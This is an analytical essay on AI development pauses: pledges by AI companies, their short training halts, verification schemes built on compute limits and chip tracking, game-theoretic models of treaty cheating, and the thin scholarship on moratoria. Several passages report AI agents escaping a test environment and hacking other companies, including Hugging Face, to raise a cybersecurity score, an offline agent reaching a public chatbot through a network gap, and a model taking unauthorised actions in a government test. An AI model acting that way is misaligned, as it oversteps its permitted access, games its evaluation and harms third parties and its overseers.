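More than 30,000 people signed the open letter of March 2023 that asked for a six-month pause. Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026) acknowledges that the letter "was not heeded". Two months after the letter, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but their companies kept building AI. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 had the support of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected AI researchers, but it wasn't binding either.

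Anthropic once committed to pausing unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan explained in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* that such promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute found the same retreat from safety pledges across the largest companies.

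In June Anthropic made a conditional offer instead. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI, was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its own systems, and warns that AI might eventually design its successors without human help. Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development. They wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers did so too and there were a way to verify it. Companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and the agreement would have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides.

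This is how a company in a trust game would behave. In a prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic would do better to continue after its rivals had stopped, but it would still have a reason to make the offer, since it would lose nothing by making it and might persuade others to stop. The wording, "we expect that we would", is also not a promise.

The fast.ai co-founder Jeremy Howard, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), objected that Anthropic was using its best model for its own research while restricting others. He suggested that the leading company do the reverse, so that the most advanced AI would stop advancing. He did not want a slowdown himself but was pointing out what he saw as an inconsistency. His remedy would probably fail because rivals using the leader's model could overtake it and keep advancing. But he is right that a company asking for a collective pause could show its sincerity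 by giving something up first.

In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into other companies, including Hugging Face, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories said every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

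By September Amodei was asking for an immediate slowdown rather than the option of one. His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) were that AI was speeding up AI research and that a more capable group of agents behaving like those in the Hugging Face incident could have done catastrophic damage. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because researchers could have learned little about dangerous AI from the models of the time. He believes they can learn much more from current models, and that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

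Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. This is better evidence of its intentions than the June offer, because Anthropic gives something up by letting outsiders watch. But Amodei says pacing "does not mean halting model training", so even his full plan is not a moratorium on developing AI.

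OpenAI made its own commitments the same month. Lehane (2026), its head of global affairs, promises in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company will slow or stop work on systems it can't make safe enough. This promise leaves OpenAI to decide which risks are unacceptable. Lehane also asks for mandatory national rules and shared international standards for when development should slow or stop.

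### Halts inside the companies

The companies have also stopped some of their own work.

| Company | What stopped | For how long | What the halt did not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | One type of training on the latest models it planned to release | Two weeks, with its largest planned run still on hold on August 18 | Smaller-scale training and work on products |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some | Other training environments |
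| OpenAI, from September 20 | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days, until October 1 | Less capable models |

The first halt followed the Hugging Face incident and early signs that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company used the time to isolate its systems from the internet and extend its monitoring, which now adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that work on customer products continued throughout. Anthropic had similar problems, including a model that took unauthorised actions during a British government test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says most affected training had resumed by the time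 it announced the halt.

OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent meant to work offline found a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the halt was to last until the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to October 1.

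These halts show that a leading company will sometimes stop valuable work without an agreement. Both companies did so while reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. But after the incidents, each had a selfish reason to stop briefly even if its rivals continued, because another incident could have brought lawsuits, regulation or the loss of customers. OpenAI's two halts also add up to less than a month, compared with the six months that the 2023 letter requested, so they are weak evidence of whether a company would give up its lead.

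The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to resume, as the influenza researchers did in 2012, although both asked METR, an independent evaluator, to review the earlier incidents. In Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, calls the halts a good first step but says the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more positive, arguing in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that pacing means taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not waiting for a fixed period. Her version would stop a company only when its work was unsafe, but a company that sets its own standard can lower it when a rival gets ahead.

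### Binding limits

None of these appeals had led to a law or treaty that required companies to stop training more powerful AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the American government intervened after training, twice restricting or delaying access to new models in the early summer of 2026. Lehane wrote in September that the leading companies still largely set their own rules. The four California bills he endorsed cover safety assessors, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots and the screening of DNA orders, so none would limit how fast a company develops AI.

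Companies in the same country can stop together more easily than rival countries can, because one government can impose the same limit on all of them and punish any that break it. That changes the game from the one in the first table to the one in the second. This may be why executives who say they can't slow down alone keep asking for regulation. Companies may also need the government's permission to cooperate, since Amodei warns that some forms of coordination between them are legally difficult. No authority can enforce a limit on both the United States and China, so any limit between them would have to be one that both governments preferred to keep.

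### Public opinion

Voters could push a government towards such a limit. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults in late September. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans), and 8% thought too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

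People who think AI is developing too fast may not support a pause. They might want stricter rules, or be worried about their jobs, which eight in ten also wanted the government to protect. The poll took place during OpenAI's second halt, so news of the incident may have raised the figures a little. Earlier polls asked more directly. Roussel and colleagues cite one from 2023 in which about 60% of Americans supported the six-month pause, and another, by the Future of Life Institute, in which 64% wanted no superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe.

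Support at this level hasn't produced a pause, perhaps because neither party expects to win many votes on the issue. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly fewer than half of Americans thought competing with China on AI was a very important goal, yet President Trump has cited China as his reason for opposing a slowdown.

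### Lost benefits and the advantage to China

Opponents of a pause point first to what people would lose. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. An announcement that development was stopping could also make many people suddenly poorer, since Axios estimates that about 40% of the value of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI.

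A pause can be worthwhile even if many people die because of the delay. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent 10 million of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, so that a one-year pause would result in 10 million more deaths. Among people alive today, the pause would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.12 percentage points (10 million divided by the world's population). Anyone who thinks a pause would reduce the risk by less than this, or would increase it by helping a careless rival, should oppose it.

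Some opponents doubt the danger itself. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) observes that three years after the 2023 letter "humans are still around" and American unemployment is only 4.3%. This counts against predictions of early catastrophe or rapid mass unemployment. It is weak evidence about extinction, because even at a risk of 1% a year, humanity would have a 97% chance of surviving three years. The article also appeared in June, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

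The objection about China is stronger. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" and noted that the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Chinese competition would be a serious problem if only the United States stopped, as most advocates of a pause agree. Anthropic, for example, warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up.

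Advocates reply that they want both countries to stop. Alibaba's plans show that a Chinese company intends to compete while others do, but they don't show what the Chinese government would do if the United States offered a mutual pause that both sides could verify. The Baruch Plan of 1946 suggests that the terms of the offer would matter a great deal. Amodei wants pacing to preserve the American lead, and Chinese negotiators could see this much as Soviet negotiators saw the Baruch Plan.

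A promise to share the benefits might make an offer to pause more attractive. In Roussel's model, when the frontrunner has a 73% chance of winning, cutting the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the laggard's threshold for keeping to a mutual pause from 2.8 to about 1.7. The laggard would still have to believe that the winner would share the benefits once it no longer had to.

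## Whether a pause can be verified and how long it can last

When the nuclear powers banned weapons tests in 1963, they left out underground tests because those were hard to detect. Rivals who distrust each other can hardly rely on a ban they can't verify, so the scope and length of a pause depend partly on what inspectors can detect.

### Nuclear plants, data centres and biology laboratories

A nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium. Both are radioactive, so inspectors can measure them, and producing either takes specialised plants. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses the International Atomic Energy Agency as one of its models. The agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities with some 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

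Biology laboratories are much harder to check. A laboratory that grows a dangerous virus can fit in an ordinary building and uses much the same equipment as one that develops vaccines. Inspectors learn little from counting stocks, because a tiny sample can be grown into a large one. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. The secret Soviet weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western governments learned its true size mainly from scientists who defected around the end of the Cold War.

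Training leading AI models is closer to the nuclear case. One Nvidia H100 chip draws about as much electricity as an average American home. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city, and satellites can detect its power lines and waste heat. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. AI training therefore meets Sandberg's condition that a banned technology should need large, expensive and visible facilities.

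The chips that train a forbidden model can also run a permitted one, so verifying a pause requires finding out how the chips are used as well as where they are. Research into better training methods is more like biology, because a few people may be able to do it with ordinary equipment.

### The draft agreement

The most detailed plan for verifying an AI pause is a draft agreement that Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. The institute considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone. Barnett co-wrote the draft, so his later work on the subject is not an independent check on it.

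The draft starts by limiting the number of operations, or individual calculations, used to train a model. Using more than 10²⁴ would be illegal. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to hand over its code and data in advance, use only approved methods and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller projects would need no permission. Developers had already exceeded the 10²⁴ limit with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using such models but could not retrain them on a large scale.

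To enforce the limit, governments would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners would keep their chips and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues chose the number 16 because so small a cluster would need two years to reach the limit:

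| Size of cluster (H100s) | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | How easily could outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Intelligence agencies probably could |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Probably with difficulty |
| 16 | 2 years | With great difficulty |

Satellites are little help in finding the smaller clusters, so inspectors would depend on sales records, interviews and local police. Those methods would work if a government sincerely wants to find its companies' chips, but not if it is hiding its own. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and nobody has reliable records of where those are.

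Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making them. Inside the data centres, they would check what the chips were doing, for example by measuring power use, installing tamper-proof cameras and rerunning samples of the declared work. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables might prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Scher and colleagues think chips that reliably report their own use are two to five years away. Until then, people would have to be on site, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify.

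The United States and China would run the agreement through a council that acts only by consensus. Each could request surprise inspections, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 a year in any country. But the council would have to approve each inspection, so either country could veto an inspection of itself. To compensate, the draft lets any member act on its own credible evidence, first with measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or air strikes on data centres. That threat might deter a small country, but the United States and China might not believe it from each other, because attacking a nuclear power would be so dangerous.

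### Why a fixed limit decays

Even with perfect inspections, a fixed limit would weaken as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If a dangerous system needs 10²⁶ operations to train today, in five years it would need 10²⁶ ÷ 3⁵, or about 4 × 10²³, which is below the legal limit. The table shows how long two clusters would take to train it then, at the speeds assumed above.

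| Years of progress | Operations needed | Time on 1,000 H100s | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 3 years | 200 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 13 months | 67 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4 months | 22 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 6 weeks | 7 years |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2 weeks | 2.5 years |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 5 days | 10 months |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips is not much of a threat at first, because it would have to run undetected for three years, but two years later it would need to run for only four months.

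How long a limit on computation lasts depends more on the rate of progress than on the exact limit. If the computation needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, a system that now needs 100 times the limit will fall below it after ln 100 ÷ ln *r* years. If the need falls threefold each year, that takes 4.2 years. Barnett reports estimates as high as sixtyfold, which would leave about 13 months. If restrictions on research slowed progress to a factor of 1.5, the limit would last more than 11 years. Officials could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to find ever smaller clusters.

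For this reason the draft would restrict research on more efficient training, on training spread across many sites and on better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to two years of ordinary progress.

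Scher and colleagues think research restrictions are enforceable because AI research depends on few people. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential, and that about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. Under their proposal, officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre did for Soviet nuclear scientists after the Soviet Union collapsed.

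Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a government can enforce such rules at home, since most researchers and companies will not risk prosecution. He also expects progress to slow during a pause, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. His main worry is a secret state programme in a rival country, which foreign inspectors could easily miss. The draft offers whistleblowers asylum for this reason. The Soviet defectors show that whistleblowers can matter, but they came forward long after the Soviet programme had begun.

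### How governments could lose the option

If AI systems can do the research themselves, keeping track of a few thousand people is no longer enough. This is one of fifteen ways Barnett thinks governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. He used the draft agreement as his model of restraint and asked which developments would make it unworkable. He then judged how reversible each development would be and which of the others it would cause or worsen.

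He considers five almost impossible to reverse: continued progress in training methods, a new approach to AI that needs much less computing, and a catastrophically dangerous model being developed, being released, or escaping to operate independently. Six more would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to places where nobody can track them and society's growing dependence on AI. The remaining four, such as a government's refusal to admit inspectors, could be reversed if politicians changed their minds.

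What inspectors have to control depends on which models count as dangerous. Barnett includes any model that could substantially help develop a catastrophically harmful one. Once such a model exists, inspectors have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. The files of the largest openly available models total about 1,000 gigabytes. The draft agreement would leave clusters with up to 1,280 gigabytes of memory unmonitored, so an unmonitored cluster could probably run one of these models.

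When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they thought existing models were not capable enough for this to be a serious problem. That was less certain by June 2026, when Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code. Writing code is only part of AI research, so this does not prove that models have become capable enough, but the draft needs a new argument for allowing continued use of existing models.

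Barnett's ratings are his own judgements, and he gives no probabilities or dates. He admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are and concludes that governments should act early. But someone could make the same argument every year without ever being shown wrong. The argument is more persuasive for modest precautions than for an immediate halt, and he mostly recommends modest precautions. Governments would track chips, require new ones to report their location, encourage small customers to rent computing power rather than buy it, and fund research on monitoring.

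He wants export controls to keep chip manufacturing in few countries, and he also wants the United States and China to build enough trust for mutual inspections. The controls could make that trust harder to build, because Chinese leaders may see restrictions on chipmaking equipment as an attempt to hold their country back.

### Plan A and the agreement clock

A country that is pausing also needs time to respond when it catches a rival cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much time it would have, as a test for pauses such as Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI matched the top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, all training would take place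 in audited clusters, and research would be transparent.

Plan A pauses too late by Barnett's definition, because AI at the level of top experts could do AI research. The inspectors would therefore have to monitor how people used existing models throughout the five years.

Gan raises a different problem: a country that breaks a pause can catch up faster the longer the pause has lasted, if countries keep adding chips. In his model, two countries stop developing AI when one is six months behind the other, but their computing power continues to double every six months. If the country that is behind secretly resumes on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. It needs more than six because it had been learning mostly from the leader, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. If it waits a year before cheating, it has more chips and needs only 8.6 months. After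 two years it needs 5.7. The gap between the two countries' AI systems stays the same during the pause, so a government that watched only those systems would not notice that it had less time to respond.

Gan then works out how long both countries would keep paying for enough inspection to deter cheating. He assigns invented values of 2.5 to a mutual pause, 1 to a race and 3.2 to successful cheating. A country caught in time ends up in a race, so cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught is about 32% (0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5). As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the chance of catching a cheater at 32%, which costs more. Neither country will pay more than 1.5, its gain from pausing rather than racing. Under Gan's assumptions, inspection costs more than that once the time to respond falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 19.

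| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both countries would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never worth starting |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The rivals are equal, and a breakout needs 12 months to become decisive | 12.4 |

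Plan A's pause would last 60 months, so it would be at risk of collapsing under any of these assumptions. But the dates depend heavily on invented numbers. When Gan uses the much greater risks of the AI Futures Project's scenario, the agreement works only between months 6 and 10. Before month 6, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone.

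The model also treats a country as defeated once a rival passes the level at which that country froze, yet in Gan's simulation a leader that does nothing until a three-year pause ends still reaches the final stage first. But his standard for deterrence is low, because a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of success. To reduce that to 10% at the price they are willing to pay, the two countries would need about 41 months to respond, and they never have more than 12. Gan's inspections could deter a government that weighs costs and benefits as he assumes, but could not be relied on to stop one that misjudged its chances.

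The most useful lesson is that the time to respond shrinks in the model only because computing power keeps growing. If both countries stopped adding computing power, the follower would still need 12 months, however long the pause had lasted. The draft agreement lets its council cap the production of AI chips, and Gan's results are a strong argument for including that cap in any pause longer than about a year. But a cap would cost the chip companies a great deal and limit the permitted uses of AI.

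### What a pause achieves before it ends

Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world, but he doubts that this confidence could last for decades. He uses an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match the paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half.

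A pause of a few years could still be worthwhile, because researchers would presumably do the easiest and most valuable safety work first. Carlsmith puts the annual risk of other existential catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics, at roughly 0.1%, and an average person's annual risk of dying at about 0.75%. He calculates that, even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. The decision therefore depends on how fast the risk is falling, so a pause during which researchers learn nothing is not worthwhile even if AI is very dangerous.

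This reasoning counts against very strict termination conditions. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once safety researchers have a record of success over several years and experts agree that the methods work. Carlsmith warns that people who wait for near-certainty may prolong a pause after it has stopped doing much good.

Carlsmith and Scher and colleagues also disagree about how researchers should use the time a pause provides. Carlsmith wants them to study real AI systems and to have AI do much of the safety research. Scher and colleagues call relying on AI for this research an irresponsible gamble, because the early systems might be unable to solve the problem or might not be trying to. If Carlsmith is right, a complete halt would deprive researchers of what they most need to study. But safety research can also reveal ways to make AI more capable, and those could leak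 to secret projects and shorten the pause.

Restarting safely creates a similar problem. Within one country, a regulator can examine a company's secret methods and approve its next model without telling competitors. An international body would need staff whom both the United States and China trusted. Carlsmith expects each government to assume that anything it showed such a body would reach the other, so the leading country might have to give up its lead to get permission to continue.

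AI researchers use the term "overhang" for the sudden advance that might follow a pause, and Gan's model gives a rough idea of its size. In the model, going from AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months at full speed. If a country pauses for three years at the start of this stage while its computing power keeps doubling every six months, it restarts with 64 times as much and finishes the stage in 3.6 months. The three-year pause therefore delays the result by less than 22 months.

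Gan nevertheless finds that a three-year mutual pause with safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80% in a race to 2.3%. This is only weak evidence that overhangs are harmless, because his equations make a rapid advance no more dangerous than a slow one of the same size and leave out the difficulty that schools, courts and armies would have in adapting within four months. He also assumes that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the other country also continues to the end, a two-year pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

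To prevent a sudden race when a pause ends, Carlsmith proposes keeping the controls in place and approving one step at a time, so that everyone doesn't resume at once. A cap on chips would also help. Both remedies require inspectors to stay after the pause is over.

### The surveillance objection

Many people who would accept inspections of data centres would object to officials questioning scientists about their ideas. Carlsmith finds chip controls somewhat frightening, but thinks the surveillance needed for high confidence that nobody anywhere was doing secret research would be far worse. He also worries about who would be in charge. Under the draft agreement, two governments would hold a veto over AI policy for the whole world, with no fixed end date, and other members could only make recommendations.

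Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the alternative is more dangerous because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. This is a good answer for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is unlikely or far away would be giving up liberty to prevent a speculative danger.

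They also point to precedents in the United States, which already inspects nuclear facilities and treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. This shows that a democracy can restrict a narrow field of research for decades and remain a democracy. But nuclear weapons design never had millions of civilian users, and it is unclear whether the secrecy rule is constitutional, because the government dropped the case that might have tested it.

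Safeguards could reduce the danger. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring transparency, and having powers expire unless they are renewed. The draft has a review conference every three years but no expiry clause. Adding one would protect people against permanent surveillance, but a government that wanted to resume development could wait for the expiry date.

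The best reply to the objection is that refusing to restrict research could lead to more surveillance later. If the computation needed falls threefold each year, after five years inspectors who want the same assurance will have to look for clusters 243 times smaller. The threshold would drop from 16 H100s to less than a tenth of a single H100, which is within the range of a home computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. A government that had refused to question a few thousand researchers would then have to search millions of homes or let the pause end.

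## Why moratoria have been studied so little

Models of a pause depend on invented numbers partly because scholars have collected so few facts about real pauses. They have written at length about particular moratoria but have rarely compared them, so nobody can look up how often a moratorium lasts as long as planned or which conditions for ending one tend to work.

When Herzog and Parson reviewed the literature in 2016, they called it "strikingly thin". Most studies described only one case each. They found only three works that tried to draw general conclusions about how moratoria begin, work or end. Cook-Deegan's paper on research moratoria relied on two cases, and so did Lieberman, Gray and Groom's comparison of whaling with modified crops. A 2012 article on international law by W. Yin made broader claims, but Herzog and Parson considered its evidence perfunctory.

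Herzog and Parson had a reason to stress the gap, since they were offering a framework to fill it. Their selection rules suggest the gap was narrower than it sounds. They included only moratoria that other scholars had already written enough about, and twelve qualified. Good descriptions of individual moratoria existed, but hardly anyone had compared them.

People who study human extinction noticed a similar gap. In 2021, Cremer and Kemp asked why their colleagues so rarely looked for ways to stop dangerous technologies. A year later, Maas wrote for Verfassungsblog that proposals to avert advanced AI altogether had received little attention. Neither work counted publications, so these are impressions, and they come from inside a small community. They are also not fully independent, because Maas thanked Kemp for comments on his essay.

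Differential technological development, the favoured alternative to moratoria, had also received little academic study. Sandbrink and colleagues knew of no comprehensive academic article on it before their own, and said that earlier discussion had stayed "within a limited community". This suggests that academics had neglected the whole question of how to influence the timing of technologies, including by stopping them. If they had neglected moratoria because they had found something better, we would expect a large literature on the better option.

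### Testing the explanations

People have cited several beliefs and obstacles to explain why moratoria have been studied so little. There is good evidence that most of these exist, but much less evidence that they kept anyone from doing the research.

One obvious possible reason is the belief that technology cannot be stopped. Maas writes that researchers often ignored proposals to avert AI because they expected military and economic competition to defeat such proposals. The belief is still current. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, a 2026 commentary from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, holds that knowledge, "once spread, cannot be uninvented". It cites a June 2026 order in which the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. The company noted that people could already reproduce the flagged vulnerability in rival systems.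 But this is evidence about withdrawing finished models, which is harder than not developing them.

Belief in inevitability may explain why extinction researchers have neglected moratoria, but it cannot explain neglect among scholars who reject that belief, as most specialists in science and technology studies do. *Technologies in Decline* (2023), edited by Koretsky, Stegmaier and two colleagues, describes an "innovation bias" in the disciplines that study technology. Historians, economists and sociologists have mainly asked how new technologies emerge and how to support them. The editors attribute this bias to the modern habit of treating technology as a means of progress.

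A related explanation is that researchers thought stopping was possible but too difficult to be worth their effort. Cremer and Kemp report this view among effective altruists, and Katja Grace encountered it in conversation. The view is partly circular, because nobody could judge the difficulty well without the research it discouraged. This explanation fits the timing of later work on AI, since interest in how to pause AI grew after the open letter of March 2023 showed that many people would support a pause. However, AI was also becoming more capable and more frightening, which would have increased interest anyway.

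Cremer and Kemp suspect that some scholars did not want to find a way to stop technology. Bostrom's 2013 typology of existential catastrophes includes a future in which humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. Anyone who accepts this classification has a reason not to look for ways to stop technology permanently. Maas confirms that longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, generally think advanced AI should be built eventually. He adds that the more they doubt that AI can be made safe, the more they should favour giving it up.

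The value is well documented, but whether it influenced what people chose to study is conjecture. Cremer and Kemp say it is unclear whether these scholars think technology cannot be stopped or do not want it stopped. The value also does not explain why lawyers and political scientists, few of whom share it, neglected moratoria too. Cremer and Kemp also point to the technology fortunes that pay for much of the research on extinction. But one of their examples, the Future of Life Institute, began with $10 million from Elon Musk and went on to organise the 2023 pause letter.

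Maas attributes pessimism about restraint to the difficulty of seeing technologies that were never built. This explains why historians know little about cancelled projects, but it is a poor reason to neglect moratoria, which people usually announce in public and debate in print.

Confused terminology is an easier explanation to document. Herzog and Parson count a draft declaration from a 2014 conference among eighteen proposals for a climate-engineering moratorium, although one of its authors told them it was not a moratorium proposal. A researcher who searched only for "moratorium" would miss such cases, along with most work on "phase-out", "discontinuation" or "exnovation" (the deliberate removal of a technology from use). The confusion may be a result of neglect as well as a cause, because scholars tend to settle their definitions once enough of them work on the same subject and have to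 understand one another.

Some people think scholars avoid the subject for fear of ridicule. The geographer Dekeyser, in *“Technophobe!” A Short History of An Insult*, traces the word "technophobe" to a 1946 book by the economics journalist Henry Hazlitt, who used it against trade unions that resisted automation. Dekeyser argues that the label lets people dismiss a judgement about technology as a psychological defect instead of answering it. In 2016 an American think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, gave its annual "Luddite Award" to scientists and other prominent people who had warned about AI.

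This shows that critics of technology attract insults, but not that any scholar dropped a project because of them. In one case, the insults led to more research. According to 99% Invisible's *Blood in the Machine*, the journalist Brian Merchant was called a Luddite so often when he criticised technology companies that he became curious and wrote a book about the original Luddites. A young researcher without a job might react differently, but nobody seems to have studied this.

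The division of the subject among disciplines is well documented, and this explanation best fits the pattern of missing research. Sardo and Pfotenhauer, in *Technology discontinuation as a continuous process* (2025), find relevant work in public policy, management, innovation studies, and science and technology studies. The three general works that Herzog and Parson found came from bioethics, politics and international law. If lawyers write about whaling and bioethicists write about embryos, each moratorium can be reasonably well studied without anyone comparing them.

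Moratoria may also have been studied little because demand for lessons from the past arises during a controversy, and no profession needs those lessons once it is over. This too is conjecture, based on the timing of the general studies. Cook-Deegan wrote for a commission that had to advise on cloning, and Herzog and Parson wrote during a dispute over climate engineering.

### What arms control and bioethics can teach

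Arms control is the older field most relevant to the study of rivals. Its scholars know a great deal about inspections, bargaining and how governments break or leave agreements. But they mostly study weapons that governments own and have already built. A private company developing a product for sale has different reasons to continue, and its government may not know what the company is doing.

Export controls are a closer parallel, because they can restrict knowledge as well as objects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that the United States classified cryptographic techniques as a "defense article" until 1996, which limited how private companies could develop and use them. Cryptography would be a valuable comparison because the government restrained a useful civilian technology for years before its controls failed.

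Bioethics has better evidence about scientists. Commissions and review boards leave records, so researchers can find out what the rules were and sometimes who broke them. The main weakness of this evidence is that most cases involve laboratories that depend on public money or professional approval. Ethicists also tend to focus more on whether an activity is acceptable than on how suspending it would work.

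The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, for example, has proposed a ban until 2050 on research that might create conscious, suffering machines. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) discusses the idea as a policy option but leaves open nearly all the details that determine whether a moratorium can work: when it should start, how long it should last, what it should cover, and what discoveries would justify ending it early or extending it.

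### Research on ending established technologies

A growing number of scholars study how societies get rid of technologies they already use, such as coal power and leaded petrol. Adrian Rinscheid and two colleagues surveyed part of this work for *Technologies in Decline* by searching for English-language publications that mentioned phase-outs in connection with the environment. They found 868 from 1976 to 2021, in 406 journals and other outlets. From 2016, the number published each year grew by about 29% annually, compared with roughly 5% for science as a whole.

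These numbers are consistent with Herzog and Parson's count, which included only works that drew general conclusions about moratoria. Most of the 868 publications concern established technologies, and many are about chemistry or engineering. The survey left out phase-outs with no environmental purpose. Of the publications from the years up to 2005, 42% were about chemicals that damage the ozone layer. That share fell to 7% in 2016–2021, when more than half were about climate change.

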